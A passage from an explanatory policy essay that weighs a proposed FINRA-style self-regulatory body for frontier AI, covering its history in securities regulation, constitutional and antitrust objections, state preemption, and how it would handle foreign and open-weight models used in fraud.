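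Thomas also argues that compliance costs would not keep newcomers out, because building a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. That is reasonable for Anthropic's competitors but not for agent platforms, which can be small startups. A conduct body would need to give small members lighter duties, or it could entrench companies that already have large fraud teams. Putting banks and brokers on the board could help balance it, since they often bear the costs of fraud that starts elsewhere, but they would also be tempted to blame AI companies for their own failures.

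In the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consulting firm Monument Advocacy suggests that any compulsory regime should expire after five years unless Congress renews it. This would force Congress to review the regime, but by then the largest members would have spent five years lobbying for the version they preferred.

### Would the government take it over?

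The Cato Institute uses the history of securities regulation to argue that a private regulator with enough power eventually becomes a government one. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left exchanges considerable freedom to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The Maloney Act of 1938 extended the approach to trading outside the exchanges and led to FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers.

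In 1975, after self-regulation had repeatedly fallen short, Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change the private bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions. Since 1983, brokers have generally had to join a self-regulator. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the dealers' association merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm. By then, according to Cato, the SEC had moved from holding its power in reserve to being directly involved in self-regulation.

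Cato fears that a single AI regulator would attract the same supervision and lose the speed that justified creating it. Cato would prefer several specialized private bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the field. For example, the cybersecurity agency might supervise one and the health department another. The government would keep the power to compel disclosure, punish companies or block models, or would at least have to review such decisions before they took effect.

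This division makes sense for trading abuse, because the SEC and the CFTC already know the markets. It works less well for a scam that involves a chatbot, a messaging app and a bank transfer, since each body might think the case belongs to another. Cato also admits that companies could look for the most lenient supervisor.

Thomas would keep one SRO and restrict the agency. The agency could edit rules only on listed subjects, would have to give reasons, and could be sued. But Cato concedes that some of the SEC's expansion was justified, and closer supervision of a lax regulator would help fraud victims. A slower body is a bigger problem when examiners have to approve a new model than when they review last month's bans.

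### Is it constitutional?

There are two separate constitutional objections, and changing the design answers one much better than the other.

Congress can't hand government power to a private body and leave it unsupervised. Alpine Securities, a broker that FINRA tried to expel, raised this issue in court. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington made a preliminary finding that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the merits. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner piece.

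An AI self-regulatory body could reduce this risk by having the government agency that oversees it approve its rules and review serious sanctions before they take effect. Anthropic could still close a scammer's account immediately under its own contract. But a ban that federal law required every provider to enforce would be much closer to government punishment and would need prompt outside review.

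The other objection is that FINRA enforces federal law without officers appointed as the Constitution requires. Morgan (2026) makes this argument in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. This is an advocate's position, but if courts accepted it, more SEC review might not make FINRA, or a similar body for AI, constitutional.

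Thomas's design is particularly vulnerable to this argument. He wants a board that the president can't remove, because *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will. Morgan would see that protection as the defect. Congress could have the president nominate the board and the Senate confirm it, but the board would then lose much of the independence Thomas wants. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas has written a paper on whether such a body could survive in court. He also argues that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

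A voluntary body that only sets standards and shares evidence would face fewer constitutional problems, but companies could leave when its demands became expensive.

### Would it replace public rules?

Steele (2026) writes for the Roosevelt Institute that a self-regulatory body can be one part of AI regulation but never all of it, and warns against a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups went further in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups want the government, not AI companies, to set binding standards, and they want states to remain free to adopt stricter ones.

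Thomas can reply that an agency would approve every rule under his plan. But the fear of losing state laws is reasonable, because he also presents the SRO as part of a political bargain in which safety advocates get enforceable rules and the industry may get a federal law that overrides state ones.

Letting membership shield companies from state lawsuits could weaken enforcement against fraud. State attorneys general have brought many of the recent cases against OpenAI and Meta, and a private body might never bring a case that embarrassed its largest members. Congress could avoid the problem by stating that membership is no defense against consumer protection suits. Companies would then have less reason to join, so membership would probably have to be compulsory.

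### Could competitors legally share a blacklist?

Competitors that agree not to serve someone may be breaking antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas broker who was not a member, and refused to give him a hearing or a reason. The Supreme Court held that the exchange's duty to regulate its members did not excuse this treatment.

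The parallel with banned AI users is close. A conduct body that gave users reasons and a hearing would treat them more fairly and probably have a better legal defense. Companies can further reduce their legal risk by exchanging evidence and each deciding for itself whom to ban. For a compulsory shared ban list, they would want Congress to pass an exemption like the one Thomas proposes for safety standards. The exemption should not cover prices, or a company could use fraud prevention as an excuse to discuss what its rivals charge resellers.

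### What about foreign and open-weight models?

Under Thomas's plan, foreign companies would have to follow the SRO's rules but could not vote on them. US cloud companies and resellers could offer a foreign model only after the SRO certified it. US companies could deploy an open-weight model only if it was on a government registry, and they would have to declare that they had not weakened its safeguards.

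These rules could work when a bank buys a Chinese model through a cloud service. Thomas accepts that they would be less effective with individuals, because a determined user will still reach a foreign model. Certification is an even weaker protection against fraud, since a scammer in Cambodia can run a certified open-weight model at home.

A conduct body should therefore recruit the companies that connect agents to money and markets, wherever the model comes from. A US broker could require every agent to carry a reference number and refuse orders from any agent without one, even if the agent's model runs on the customer's own computer. The reference number would give investigators a starting point that a rule for model developers alone cannot, though it would not identify every bad user.
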